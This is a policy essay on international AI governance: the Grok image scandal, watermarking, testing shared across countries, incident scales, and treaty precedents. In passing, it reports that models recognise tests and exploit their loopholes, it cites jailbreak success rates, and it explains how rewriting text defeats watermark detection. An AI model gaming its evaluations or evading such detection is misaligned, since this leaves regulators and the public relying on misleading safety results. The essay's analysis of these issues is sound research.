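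Geopolitical Monitor reports that in the United States, California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter and some senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, said authorities wanted "any excuse for censorship", according to BOOM's *Grok Faces Global Backlash as Countries Clamp Down on Non-Consensual AI Images*.

RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the Southeast Asian measures as a pragmatic use of existing law and doesn't think cultural or religious sensibilities alone explain them. Indonesia cited its anti-pornography laws for its block, but its minister also spoke of protecting women and children. The choice of legal tool probably explains much of the difference in speed, since a ministry can block a website in a day, while an investigation that has to survive a court challenge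 takes months.

The governments had different reasons. Indonesia and India objected to obscenity, while the EU's new ban treats intimate images made without consent as sexual violence. This is what Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement, and it covers only cases where both reasons apply. A sexual image of an adult who has consented is outside the EU's ban but may still be pornography under Indonesian law. A common duty could cover realistic sexual images of identifiable people who haven't consented, and leave the rest to each country.

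There is a good case for making such a duty international. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) records that on 14 January X announced new limits on how Grok handles images of real people. xAI said it would comply "in jurisdictions where it is illegal". That may stop a user in Stockholm from undressing a photograph of Sweden's deputy prime minister, who was among the people targeted. It would not stop a user in a country with no such law, and the image can reach phones in Sweden a minute later.

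Geopolitical Monitor calls Grok an easy case in which the global response still failed. That seems too harsh, given that X changed the product within about three weeks and several governments changed their laws or planned to. But the EU struggled to use the Digital Services Act, which it already had. A company's duty to assess its own risks is weak if it can choose what to leave out. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item".

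The EU's ban on AI "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission hadn't proposed the ban, and the Council and the Parliament added it in 2026 to the package that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Enforcement will vary, as The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for it. If EU countries can't all enforce the same ban on time, a global treaty would need to allow for much longer delays.

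### How provenance marking works

Provenance marking, which records where content came from or that AI made it, asks governments to agree on much less than a rule about truth does. Developers have three main methods:

- A visible label appears on the content itself, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a video.
- A signed record travels inside the file. The software computes a short fingerprint of the content and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether the content has changed since.
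- A watermark makes small changes to the content that people don't notice but software can detect.

Text watermarks show how the detection works. In a method that researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, the model uses a secret rule before each word to sort its vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part, then favours the green words. If each part is half the vocabulary, ordinary text of 200 words will contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above the average and would occur by chance about once in 100 million texts. If someone rewrites the text until only 110 green words are left, roughly one ordinary text in eleven would score as high, so the detector can no longer distinguish it from ordinary text.

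A mark in AI-generated content shows that a particular tool made it, so officials in Beijing and Brussels could run the same check and get the same answer without having to decide whether the content is true. An AI-made video would carry a mark even if it gave the correct opening hours of a polling station, while genuine footage with a false caption would not. This approach has some support even in the United States, where California passed a law in 2024 that requires large AI services to put hidden marks in images, video and audio.

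Governments would still disagree about what the mark should contain. China's hidden labels include a code for the provider and a reference number for the content. Together with China's real-name rules for online accounts, these labels could expose satirists much as a watermark with the user's name would. The UN principles also call for provenance marks, but they call for protecting users' privacy as well.

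Marks also fail in practice. A screenshot doesn't copy the signed record, cropping removes a visible label, and heavy compression can blur a watermark. A mark doesn't help viewers if the app that displays the video can't read it. Someone who runs an open-weight model can often delete the code that adds the watermark.

People who want to deceive are the most likely to remove the marks that identify AI-made clips. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 clips on a platform are AI-made, and 20 of them are meant to deceive. If the honest makers leave their marks and the deceivers remove theirs, the platform labels 80 harmless clips and misses all 20 harmful ones. An unmarked clip is then slightly more likely to be deceptive than a clip picked at random from all 1,000 (20 in 920 against 20 in 1,000), although viewers may have learned to trust unmarked clips more.

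Digitally signing real footage is a partial answer because it lets a news agency prove that a recording came from its camera. But if viewers came to expect signatures, a minister could dismiss a genuine recording by a villager with an old phone. A common technical standard for marking content makes sense, but it would be a mistake for any agreement to treat a missing signature or other mark as proof of anything.

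### Where safety and information rules overlap

Protecting children is the clearest overlap. In June 2026, G7 leaders adopted a declaration on a safer digital space for minors. According to Brookings, it calls for safety by design, age-appropriate chatbots, and coordinated action against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It also favours rules that work together over isolated national ones. The G7 is small and its declaration isn't binding, but the reactions to Grok in Jakarta and New Delhi suggest much wider support for the part about abuse material. In Geneva the following month, Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge for all countries.

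Even this agreement has limits, because the EU's new ban covers wholly synthetic abuse material, while the US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the First Amendment protects some computer-generated images if no real child was involved. A common duty could start with images of real children, as the Grok scandal did, and let countries go further.

Information integrity and safety also overlap in their technical work. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans systems designed to make intimate images without consent. The ban also covers providers whose systems foreseeably and reproducibly make such images and lack adequate safeguards. The safeguards it lists include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Developers use the same methods to stop models from helping with pathogens.

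One team of evaluators could therefore test for both. They might send a model 1,000 requests to undress a photograph of a consenting volunteer, using the usual tricks for getting round refusals, and count how many succeed. They could test for voice cloning used in fraud in a similar way. Evaluators can recognise a failure in either case without knowing anything about politics, so a safety agreement could cover these harms without becoming an agreement about what is true.

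### Governments and influence campaigns

A framework would need signatures from some countries that are also sources of covert propaganda. Since 2024 OpenAI has repeatedly banned accounts that it linked to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns.

OpenAI can see its own users' accounts, but outsiders can't easily check its conclusions. A campaign can also come from Russia without the Russian government having ordered it. Countries other than Russia and Iran run covert propaganda too. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had secretly tried to discredit a Chinese Covid vaccine in the Philippines.

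Suppose the people behind such a campaign use a chatbot to forge a leaked document and then to write articles under invented journalists' names, which they offer to real news outlets. Marking would do little to stop them. They would have no reason to leave a mark on the forgery. Even under the EU's rules, an editor who reviewed one of the articles and took responsibility for it wouldn't have to label it, because the rules make an exception for human review. That exception assumes that the editor isn't being deceived about the author.

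A ban on such campaigns could focus on deception about who is speaking, which investigators can establish without deciding whether the message is true. In the example, they could show that the journalists don't exist. Under the UN principles, states should already abstain from deliberately spreading disinformation, and a firmer text might forbid governments from using invented people or front organisations abroad. But a government that runs a secret campaign will also deny it. Without an investigator whom both sides accept, such a government would lose almost nothing by signing, while an honest signatory would give up a tool.

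Governments can also use rules on hidden sponsors for repression. Russia's "foreign agent" law, passed in 2012, is formally a disclosure law, but officials have used it to stigmatise and shut down independent media and human rights groups. To avoid this, a rule requiring speakers to reveal who pays them would need to cover governments and their contractors but exempt newspapers that receive foreign grants.

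Companies can act on some of this without a treaty. OpenAI already closes accounts, and developers could share the technical traces of a campaign with one another and with the countries it targeted. This would help Argentina or Kenya even if Russia doesn't sign a treaty.

### One text or two

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a paper Norway helped fund, contains the most developed proposal for a single text. Camelli and de Mooij want the UN's dialogue to produce one roadmap with six annexes. One annex would set a common method for evaluating frontier models, and another would be a declaration on information integrity covering marking, elections and the duties of platforms. They argue that fields such as climate and health advanced only when governments brought scattered initiatives into one agreement with annexes. A single text would also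 spare small delegations from following several negotiations at once.

Their information annex goes much further than marking. They want enforceable expectations and hope to align AI with "democratic values", which China could hardly accept. The United States would probably object to enforceable duties for platforms. So the information annex could lose the support of the two governments the safety annex needs most.

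Combining subjects can still help, because a government may accept a text it dislikes in exchange for one it wants. Suppose three governments value the two texts as follows. A negative number means that a government would rather have no text.

| | Safety text | Information text | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government P | +4 | −6 | −2 |
| Government Q | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Government R | +3 | +1 | +4 |

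If the texts are separate, P and R sign the one on safety, and Q and R sign the one on information. If governments must accept both or neither, Q also signs the safety text, but P no longer does. That is a bad trade if P is home to the leading AI companies and Q has none. If negotiators made the information text milder, so that P's loss fell from 6 to 3 and Q's gain from 5 to 4, all three would sign both. A single package therefore works only if its information text is mild enough that the governments that matter most to safety will sign.

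Optional annexes would avoid the all-or-nothing problem, but they would also remove most of the bargaining advantage, because P could sign the safety annex and ignore the other. The annexes would then work much like two separate texts that share a secretariat.

On balance, separate texts on safety and information integrity look better for now. The Paris declaration, which omits disinformation, attracted both governments and leading companies. A safety agreement could still include child abuse material and sexual images made without consent, because evaluators can test for them and the harm crosses borders. Engineers could develop a common standard for marks. Governments that want rules about elections and platforms could negotiate those among themselves, starting from the UN principles.

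Separate frameworks for safety and information integrity would disadvantage countries that fear forged election videos more than rogue AI. Once the large AI powers have their safety agreement, they will have less reason to discuss anything else. Before signing it, the countries worried about forged videos could ask for something in return, such as a guaranteed contact at each major developer who must answer within hours when a forged video appears during an election. The developer would say whether its system had made the video, and the country's courts and voters would decide what to do about it.

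## Can countries share tests and still set their own limits?

The same division of labour could apply to AI safety as a whole. Countries would agree on how to measure a risk, and each would decide how much of it to accept. In the earlier formula, they would share p and the measurable part of s, and keep their own w and T.

Sharing tests while each country sets its own limits works fairly well for measuring what a model can do, but badly for judging whether an answer is "harmful", because whoever marks the answers must first decide what is acceptable.

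### Two scientific reports

Governments already share two assessments of the evidence. One is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a team of more than 30 led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Experts nominated by governments, companies and campaign groups all commented on drafts, but the writers decided the final text. The other is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Its 40 authors come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States and China, and serve in a personal capacity.

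Bengio and colleagues found that pre-release safety tests had become less reliable because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. The UN panel adds that developers largely design the tests of their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. It also found "no comparable evaluation standards" across jurisdictions. A government that sets its own limit today may therefore have to apply it to a company's own test result, which it can't compare with anyone else's.

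The agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the panel behind the second, two other panel members were senior advisers to the first, and the second cites the first. But the panel also includes a Russian, an Iranian and an Israeli. Its other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said at the launch that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations.

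A reporter at the launch asked why the panel hadn't said whether an international body should examine models before release. Bengio replied that policy recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that avoiding them made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

The panel's report says that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" and argues against banning children from all generative AI. Both may be good advice, but they depend on how much weight a government gives to safety, education and commercial freedom.

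Some of the facts also vary by country. The panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect on jobs or wages. A single worldwide estimate would mislead at least one of the two governments, but they could still share a method and apply it separately.

### Is the UN panel independent?

*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the panel has yet to demonstrate its independence from companies or states. The panel's report names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors, but gives no amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues say this isn't evidence of capture. They also object that the panel uses developers' evidence for its claims about capabilities after warning against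 relying on developers' own assessments. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

Their complaint about consensus matters most for governments that want to set their own limits. The panel's mandate is to record disagreement as well as agreement, but its report presents a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in full. Ressa called the contents "the minimum we all agree on".

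Suppose 30 of 40 experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000, and the other ten put it at 1 in 100. The median estimate is 1 in 10,000, but the average is about 1 in 400. A government with a limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow the system if it saw only the median and refuse it if it saw only the average, so whoever chose the summary would have made the government's decision. Publishing all 40 estimates would avoid that.

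States have argued over the panel's independence from the start. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any such influence during the negotiations. When delegations voted on the members in February, the United States called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated, whom it linked to a state-owned bank. The UK urged the members to publish their procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. Tucker and colleagues were still asking for roughly the same thing in July.

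### The same questions in ten languages

Government testing institutes have gone further than the two reports by running tests together. Their network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

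*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test that Singapore led. Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) first published results in February 2025, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, so the two models tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, are now old. The testers translated about 700 English prompts into nine other languages, though some languages got only part of the set. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. People marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and a third AI model marked the same answers for comparison.

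On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The testers didn't reveal which model was which. English was usually slightly safer, and the other languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. On privacy, though, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of those prompts. In Kiswahili the two models were up to 31 percentage points apart within a category, so a hospital in Nairobi that chose between them on their English scores could easily have chosen badly.

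The results also depended on who did the marking. The AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. In four of the ten languages, they disagreed on no more than 5%. The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the AI judge accepted. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test would need. The AI judge accepted the answer, but the human marker didn't.

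Suppose a regulator requires 80% of answers to be acceptable, and an AI judge rates 85% of a model's Japanese answers acceptable. If the judge was too lenient in all of those 18.9% of cases, human markers would accept only 66% of the answers, and the model would fail instead of passing.

The network has also tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, in work led by the UK, Singapore and Japan, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) puts the pass rate in English at about 40%. The two models passed about 57% and 35% of the time in their best languages. These rates are much lower than in the earlier tests, but the models and topics were also different, which may explain part of the gap.

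### Values inside the test

Vij and colleagues call their main measure the "acceptability rate", which is accurate because the measurement itself includes a judgement about acceptance.

In the Cantonese test, Canadian testers translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong, then judged the answers by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts intended to test malicious use stopped being valid because different laws applied. Differences in manners can also distort scores. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which speakers might find rude, so a marker who counted only explicit refusals could score a polite model as less safe.

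China's tests openly include politics. A technical document that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024 requires developers to write at least 500 questions their model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The risks it lists range from discrimination to content that violates "core socialist values". The refusal rate is a clear measurement, but many other governments wouldn't want the behavior it measures.

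American tests can be political as well. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The centre also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. A laboratory in Beijing could repeat the jailbreaking test and would probably get a similar result, but it would be very unlikely to accept the American list of inaccurate narratives.

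Values can also enter a test through an AI judge, because models differ in their politics. In one of two studies the UN panel cites on this, Maarten Buyl and colleagues at Ghent University had a range of popular models describe almost 4,000 political figures in the UN's six official languages. They then measured how favourable the descriptions were. Favourability varied between models from different regions, and between languages for the same model. American models also differed from one another on progressive values.

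In the other study, Hannah Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries and found that models were more favourable to governments that control the media more tightly. Because this is only a correlation, the team also gave an open model extra training on media coordinated by the Chinese state. Its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. A developer in California could therefore unintentionally build a model that repeats some of the Chinese government's views by training it on a lot of Chinese text.

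Models' answers to moral questions vary as well. In work presented in 2025, Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave 19 models trolley problems, which ask whom to save when not everyone can be saved, in more than 100 languages. They compared the answers with about 40 million human decisions from an online experiment and found that how closely the two matched varied considerably by language. A low score means only that a model disagrees with a particular group of people, and calling it a failure requires someone to decide that this group's preferences are the right ones.

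### What survives translation

Tests of dangerous capabilities have fewer of these problems.

| | Dangerous capability | "Harmful content" |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Can the model break into this practice network? | Is this answer unacceptable? |
| What settles it | The network's own records | A marker's reading of a law or custom |
| What may differ abroad | The language and the testers' effort | What counts as a failure |

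A break-in is the same event in every country, but testers still have to agree on how hard to try. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking in on each independent attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report 5%, while one that allows 20 will report 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's first guidance on best practice, finished in July, covers this kind of problem, including settings, scoring and ways to draw out a model's full abilities.

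A shared capability test can still miss local dangers. The United Nations gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages, which a test built around American bank cards wouldn't catch. Choosing which capabilities to test is also a value judgement, but a country can add its own tests to the common list without invalidating anyone else's results.

Countries could share tests of content more easily if reviewers described each answer instead of approving or rejecting it. Reviewers could record whether an answer gives working instructions, reveals a private address or criticises a head of state. Those in Beijing and Boston could agree that a paragraph criticises the president, even though their laws treat such criticism very differently. Each government would then apply its own rule to the same description.

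The drawback is that an accurate test for criticism of the government would help censors. Democracies could reasonably refuse to help build one and share only the descriptions that concern crime, privacy and safety.

### A scale for AI accidents

Countries would also need a common way to rate how bad an incident was. Nuclear authorities have had one since 1990. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. Countries that share the scale can still disagree about whether nuclear power is worth the risk. After Fukushima, a level 7 accident, Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power, while France kept its reactors.

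The scale has weaknesses that an AI version would probably share. The country where an accident happens proposes the rating, and Japan took a month to raise Fukushima to level 7. An AI company's home government might be just as slow to admit that a model had caused serious harm abroad.

AI harms are also harder to classify. Mengesha, who treats the nuclear vocabulary as a model, points out that an AI incident may span more than one category. A cyberattack could disable a biology laboratory's safety systems, for example, and psychological harm could build up slowly among vulnerable people.

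Without any scale, people tend to count incidents. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, cite about 400 recorded AI incidents in 2019 and over 7,900 in 2024. Their figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so part of the rise may be due to increased press coverage. A count also leaves out how much harm each incident did.

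A single severity score would bring back the dispute over values, because it has to compare different kinds of harm. Suppose one incident kills 30 people and another costs businesses $100 million. The second is worse if a death counts as a $1 million loss, but the first is three times as bad if a death counts as $10 million. Rating deaths, financial losses and stolen data separately and letting each government weigh them would be better.

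Governments could build on existing definitions and categories. Brookings reports that New York and California have coordinated their definitions of AI incidents, and that participants in its July discussion talked about getting more organisations to use the OECD's categories.

### China's initiative and the problem of trust

China isn't in the measurement network. In July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems in Geneva. According to Brookings, it calls on organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarking resources. The initiative could help countries that can't afford their own tests, but it could also leave the world with two sets of tests whose scores can't be compared.

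The United States and China have little reason to trust each other's evaluators. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says its testing centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a government body but unlikely to reassure Chinese officials. American officials would be equally wary of a test from an institute under a Chinese ministry. Even friendly governments don't always test together. The United States belongs to the network but isn't among the participants Vij and colleagues list.

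Secrecy makes sharing tests harder, and governments are least willing to show each other the most useful ones, the capability tests that work best across countries. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive material on biological, chemical and cyber dangers. A published test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it.

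As a partial technical fix, a laboratory could publish a digital fingerprint of its secret questions, like the one in a signed media file, before testing a model. Later it could show the questions to a few foreign inspectors, who would check them against the fingerprint. A match would prove that the laboratory hadn't changed the test after seeing the results, but not that the questions were good.

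Most countries couldn't run such a test. The UN panel found that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. France's institute suggests starting with light tests and running deeper ones only when the result could change a decision. That helps a small team use its time well, but it will still depend on larger teams for the hardest work. Rivalry between countries could make shared results more credible. If American and Chinese laboratories reported the same score for a model, Kenya would have better grounds for believing it than if the matching scores came from two close allies.

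### An experiment that could settle it

Laboratories in the United States, China and Kenya could each test the same models on the same break-in tasks, with the same tools and number of attempts. If each made 500 independent attempts with a model whose true success rate is 20%, chance alone would put a given pair of laboratories more than 5 percentage points apart about one time in 20. Scores of 19%, 21% and 22% would suggest that they were measuring the same thing.

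It would be a bad sign if a laboratory favoured its own country's models. If the American laboratory scored an American model at 10% and a Chinese one at 25%, while the Chinese laboratory found the reverse, national loyalty would be affecting the scores. Hiding the models' names from the testers might help, although an experienced tester could often guess them.

Governments would then apply limits they had published before seeing the scores. If two governments made opposite decisions about the same model, their different limits would explain why. But if one government refused a foreign model at 19% and allowed a domestic one with similar benefits at 25%, its published limit wouldn't explain those decisions.

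The laboratories could also label the same 500 chatbot answers twice, first as harmful or harmless and then with plain descriptions. If they disagreed widely on the first labels but hardly at all on the descriptions, the word "harmful" would be causing the disagreement, and governments could share the descriptions. If they disagreed just as much both times, sharing tests of content would be a mistake.

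Good shared measurements might bring countries' limits closer together. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which people stopped paying to prevent a catastrophe when they didn't know what threshold would trigger it, even though they would have preferred to cooperate. If rival laboratories could agree on roughly where the danger begins, governments with different appetites for risk might choose the same limit.

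## Do agreements that allow national differences work?

World trade law already has a version of this arrangement, in which countries share the science and each sets its own limit. Since 1995, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have been able to choose how much risk from food they will accept, as long as they can show a scientific assessment of that risk. The treaty that protects the ozone layer accommodated national differences by giving poorer countries more time and money. The Council of Europe's AI convention lets governments decide how widely it applies.

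### Hormones in beef

The WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, lets members set stricter rules than the international standard and even aim for zero risk. But members must base those rules on a risk assessment, and they may not treat similar risks very differently to shut out imports. In terms of the earlier formula, each country keeps its own T but has to show some evidence for p.

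The hardest test of the agreement involved beef. From 1989 the European Community, now the EU, banned imports of meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, which American farmers used widely. The United States and Canada complained to the WTO in 1996. In 1998 the WTO's appeals court, the Appellate Body, ruled that Europe could set a higher level of protection than the international standard but hadn't based its ban on a risk assessment. The European studies dealt mainly with the dangers of hormones in general rather than residues in meat from treated cattle.

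One scientist, George Lucier, had told the judges that, by his estimate, about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and one of those cases might come from eating meat produced with oestrogen. The judges accepted that a government may rely on a minority view from respected scientists. But Lucier hadn't studied residues in meat specifically, and they thought his estimate wasn't enough to support a ban. A government with zero tolerance could have refused the beef at one case in a million, so the ruling was about the evidence for p and didn't challenge Europe's choice of T.

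Europe had until May 1999 to comply but kept its ban. WTO arbitrators then allowed the United States to put punitive tariffs on $116.8 million of European exports a year, a little over half the $202 million it had requested. The 100% duties applied to Roquefort cheese, truffles and mustard, whose producers did not work with cattle.

In 2003 the EU made its ban on one hormone permanent and its ban on five others provisional, relying on a clause that lets a member act on limited evidence if it keeps looking for more and reviews the measure. The judges never settled whether the new ban was legal. In 2009 the two sides agreed that the EU would open a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle and the United States would phase out its tariffs. The quota later reached 45,000 tonnes a year, and the EU still refuses hormone-treated beef.

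The beef dispute lasted twenty years, but the agreement contained it. Europe could keep a rule that Europeans cared about, at the price of tariffs on roughly 30 cents of exports per person a year.

The clause on thin evidence looks useful for AI. A government could restrict a new kind of agent for a year while researchers studied it. But the "provisional" ban on five hormones has lasted more than 20 years, so an AI version would need an expiry date. It would also need judges. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked a quorum since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, so a country that loses a case can stall the ruling by appealing.

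A bigger limitation is that the food agreement restrains countries that are too strict but sets no minimum for those that are too lax. That made sense for beef, because Europe could protect Europeans by refusing the meat, and it would also make sense for a medical chatbot. But a similar agreement for AI would do nothing about a country that let a developer publish a model capable of helping to start a pandemic.

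### More time and money for poorer countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans and which destroy ozone over every country, whoever releases them. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed on the first day and agreed to halve their use of CFCs. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person a year could wait ten years longer.

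China and India stayed out at first, even with the extra time, because they expected to have to pay for substitutes that Western companies had developed. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to cover the extra cost of switching. For example, if a refrigerator production line costs $1 million with CFCs and $1.4 million without them, the fund can pay the $400,000 difference. Developing countries hold seven of the 14 seats on the committee that runs the fund. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in spending.

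Countries also had a reason to join. Parties agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the agreement, so a country that refused would lose suppliers and customers.

Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries stopped making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, apart from small exemptions. Every UN member has joined the treaty, and together they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. Scientists working for the member countries estimated in 2022 that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, and by around 2066 over Antarctica. In a simulation of a world without the treaty, by Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues, two thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065.

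The fund was only part of the reason for the success, since chemical companies also found substitutes faster than most people had expected. But the timing of China's and India's decisions is good evidence that the money influenced them, which supports the position of governments that now put access to AI first.

The Montreal Protocol is a weaker precedent for national discretion. It gave countries different deadlines and shared out the cost, but they all had to meet the same limits. No government was exempted because it cared little about ozone. Under a similar AI agreement, Kenya would get more time than Canada to set up a testing laboratory, and money to pay for it, but both would be held to the same rule on biological weapons.

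### A treaty with two large openings

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law leaves far more to each government. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to them directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". One country might therefore give people a legal right to challenge a bank's AI system, while another might only publish voluntary guidance for banks.

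This choice matters because companies build nearly all frontier models. During the negotiations, the United States and some other non-European governments pressed to leave companies out of the treaty, and the two routes were a compromise between them and the EU. The negotiators weakened the treaty before anyone had joined because they wanted to keep as many governments as possible in it.

The convention also doesn't require a party to apply its rules to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It doesn't cover national defence. If an intelligence agency and a hospital used the same model, the convention's duties might apply only to the hospital.

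Ten parties signed the convention on the first day, in September 2024: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in the first half of 2025. Signing doesn't bind a country. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. Press reports give different totals, perhaps because some count the EU as one party and others as 27 countries. The Council's treaty office keeps the legally authoritative list. The United States looks unlikely to ratify the convention while the White House opposes global governance of AI.

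### The AI record since Bletchley

Most international agreements on AI have not been treaties at all. The table covers seven of them.

| Agreement | Who agreed | Who was missing | What they agreed to do | Evidence that they did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Russia and most of the global South | Cooperate on identifying frontier risks | More summits, and a regular scientific report |
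| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; separately, 16 companies, later 20 | China's government, though the Chinese company Zhipu signed | Companies would publish safety frameworks by the next summit | Twelve companies had frameworks by the end of 2025 |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The US and the UK | Promote open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Too vague to check |
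| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | About half of the UN's members | Cooperate voluntarily on access, skills and trustworthy AI | Too vague to check |
| UN dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | Nobody signed anything; 163 countries attended | About 30 UN members | Nothing; the co-chairs summarised the discussion | Nothing to comply with |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | The US and China | Everyone else | Set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks by November | The leaders discussed AI in November; no public sign of a working channel |
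| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | The US, China, Google and Meta | Disclose known risks, build shutdown mechanisms and publish test findings | Too early to tell |

The companies that made commitments in Seoul have the best record of compliance, probably because their promise had a deadline and anyone could check whether they had kept it. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in the days before the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. But eight of the 20 companies still had no framework at the end of that year. The companies had also promised to say at what point a risk would become intolerable. That part of the promise was harder to check, and most of the frameworks are vague about it.

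### Did the American and Chinese talks happen?

Their leaders talked about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate AI dialogue the two governments had scheduled. Neither government has announced that the incident channel is working.

The US-China plan to communicate about AI incidents came out of trade diplomacy. The first exchanges took place during consultations on economic and trade issues in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At those meetings in New York, officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. After President Xi then visited Washington, both governments said they would set up a way to communicate about AI incidents and hold a dialogue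 on AI in November, as Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

US treasury secretary Scott Bessent wanted the US and China to use Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But two days before the leaders met, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

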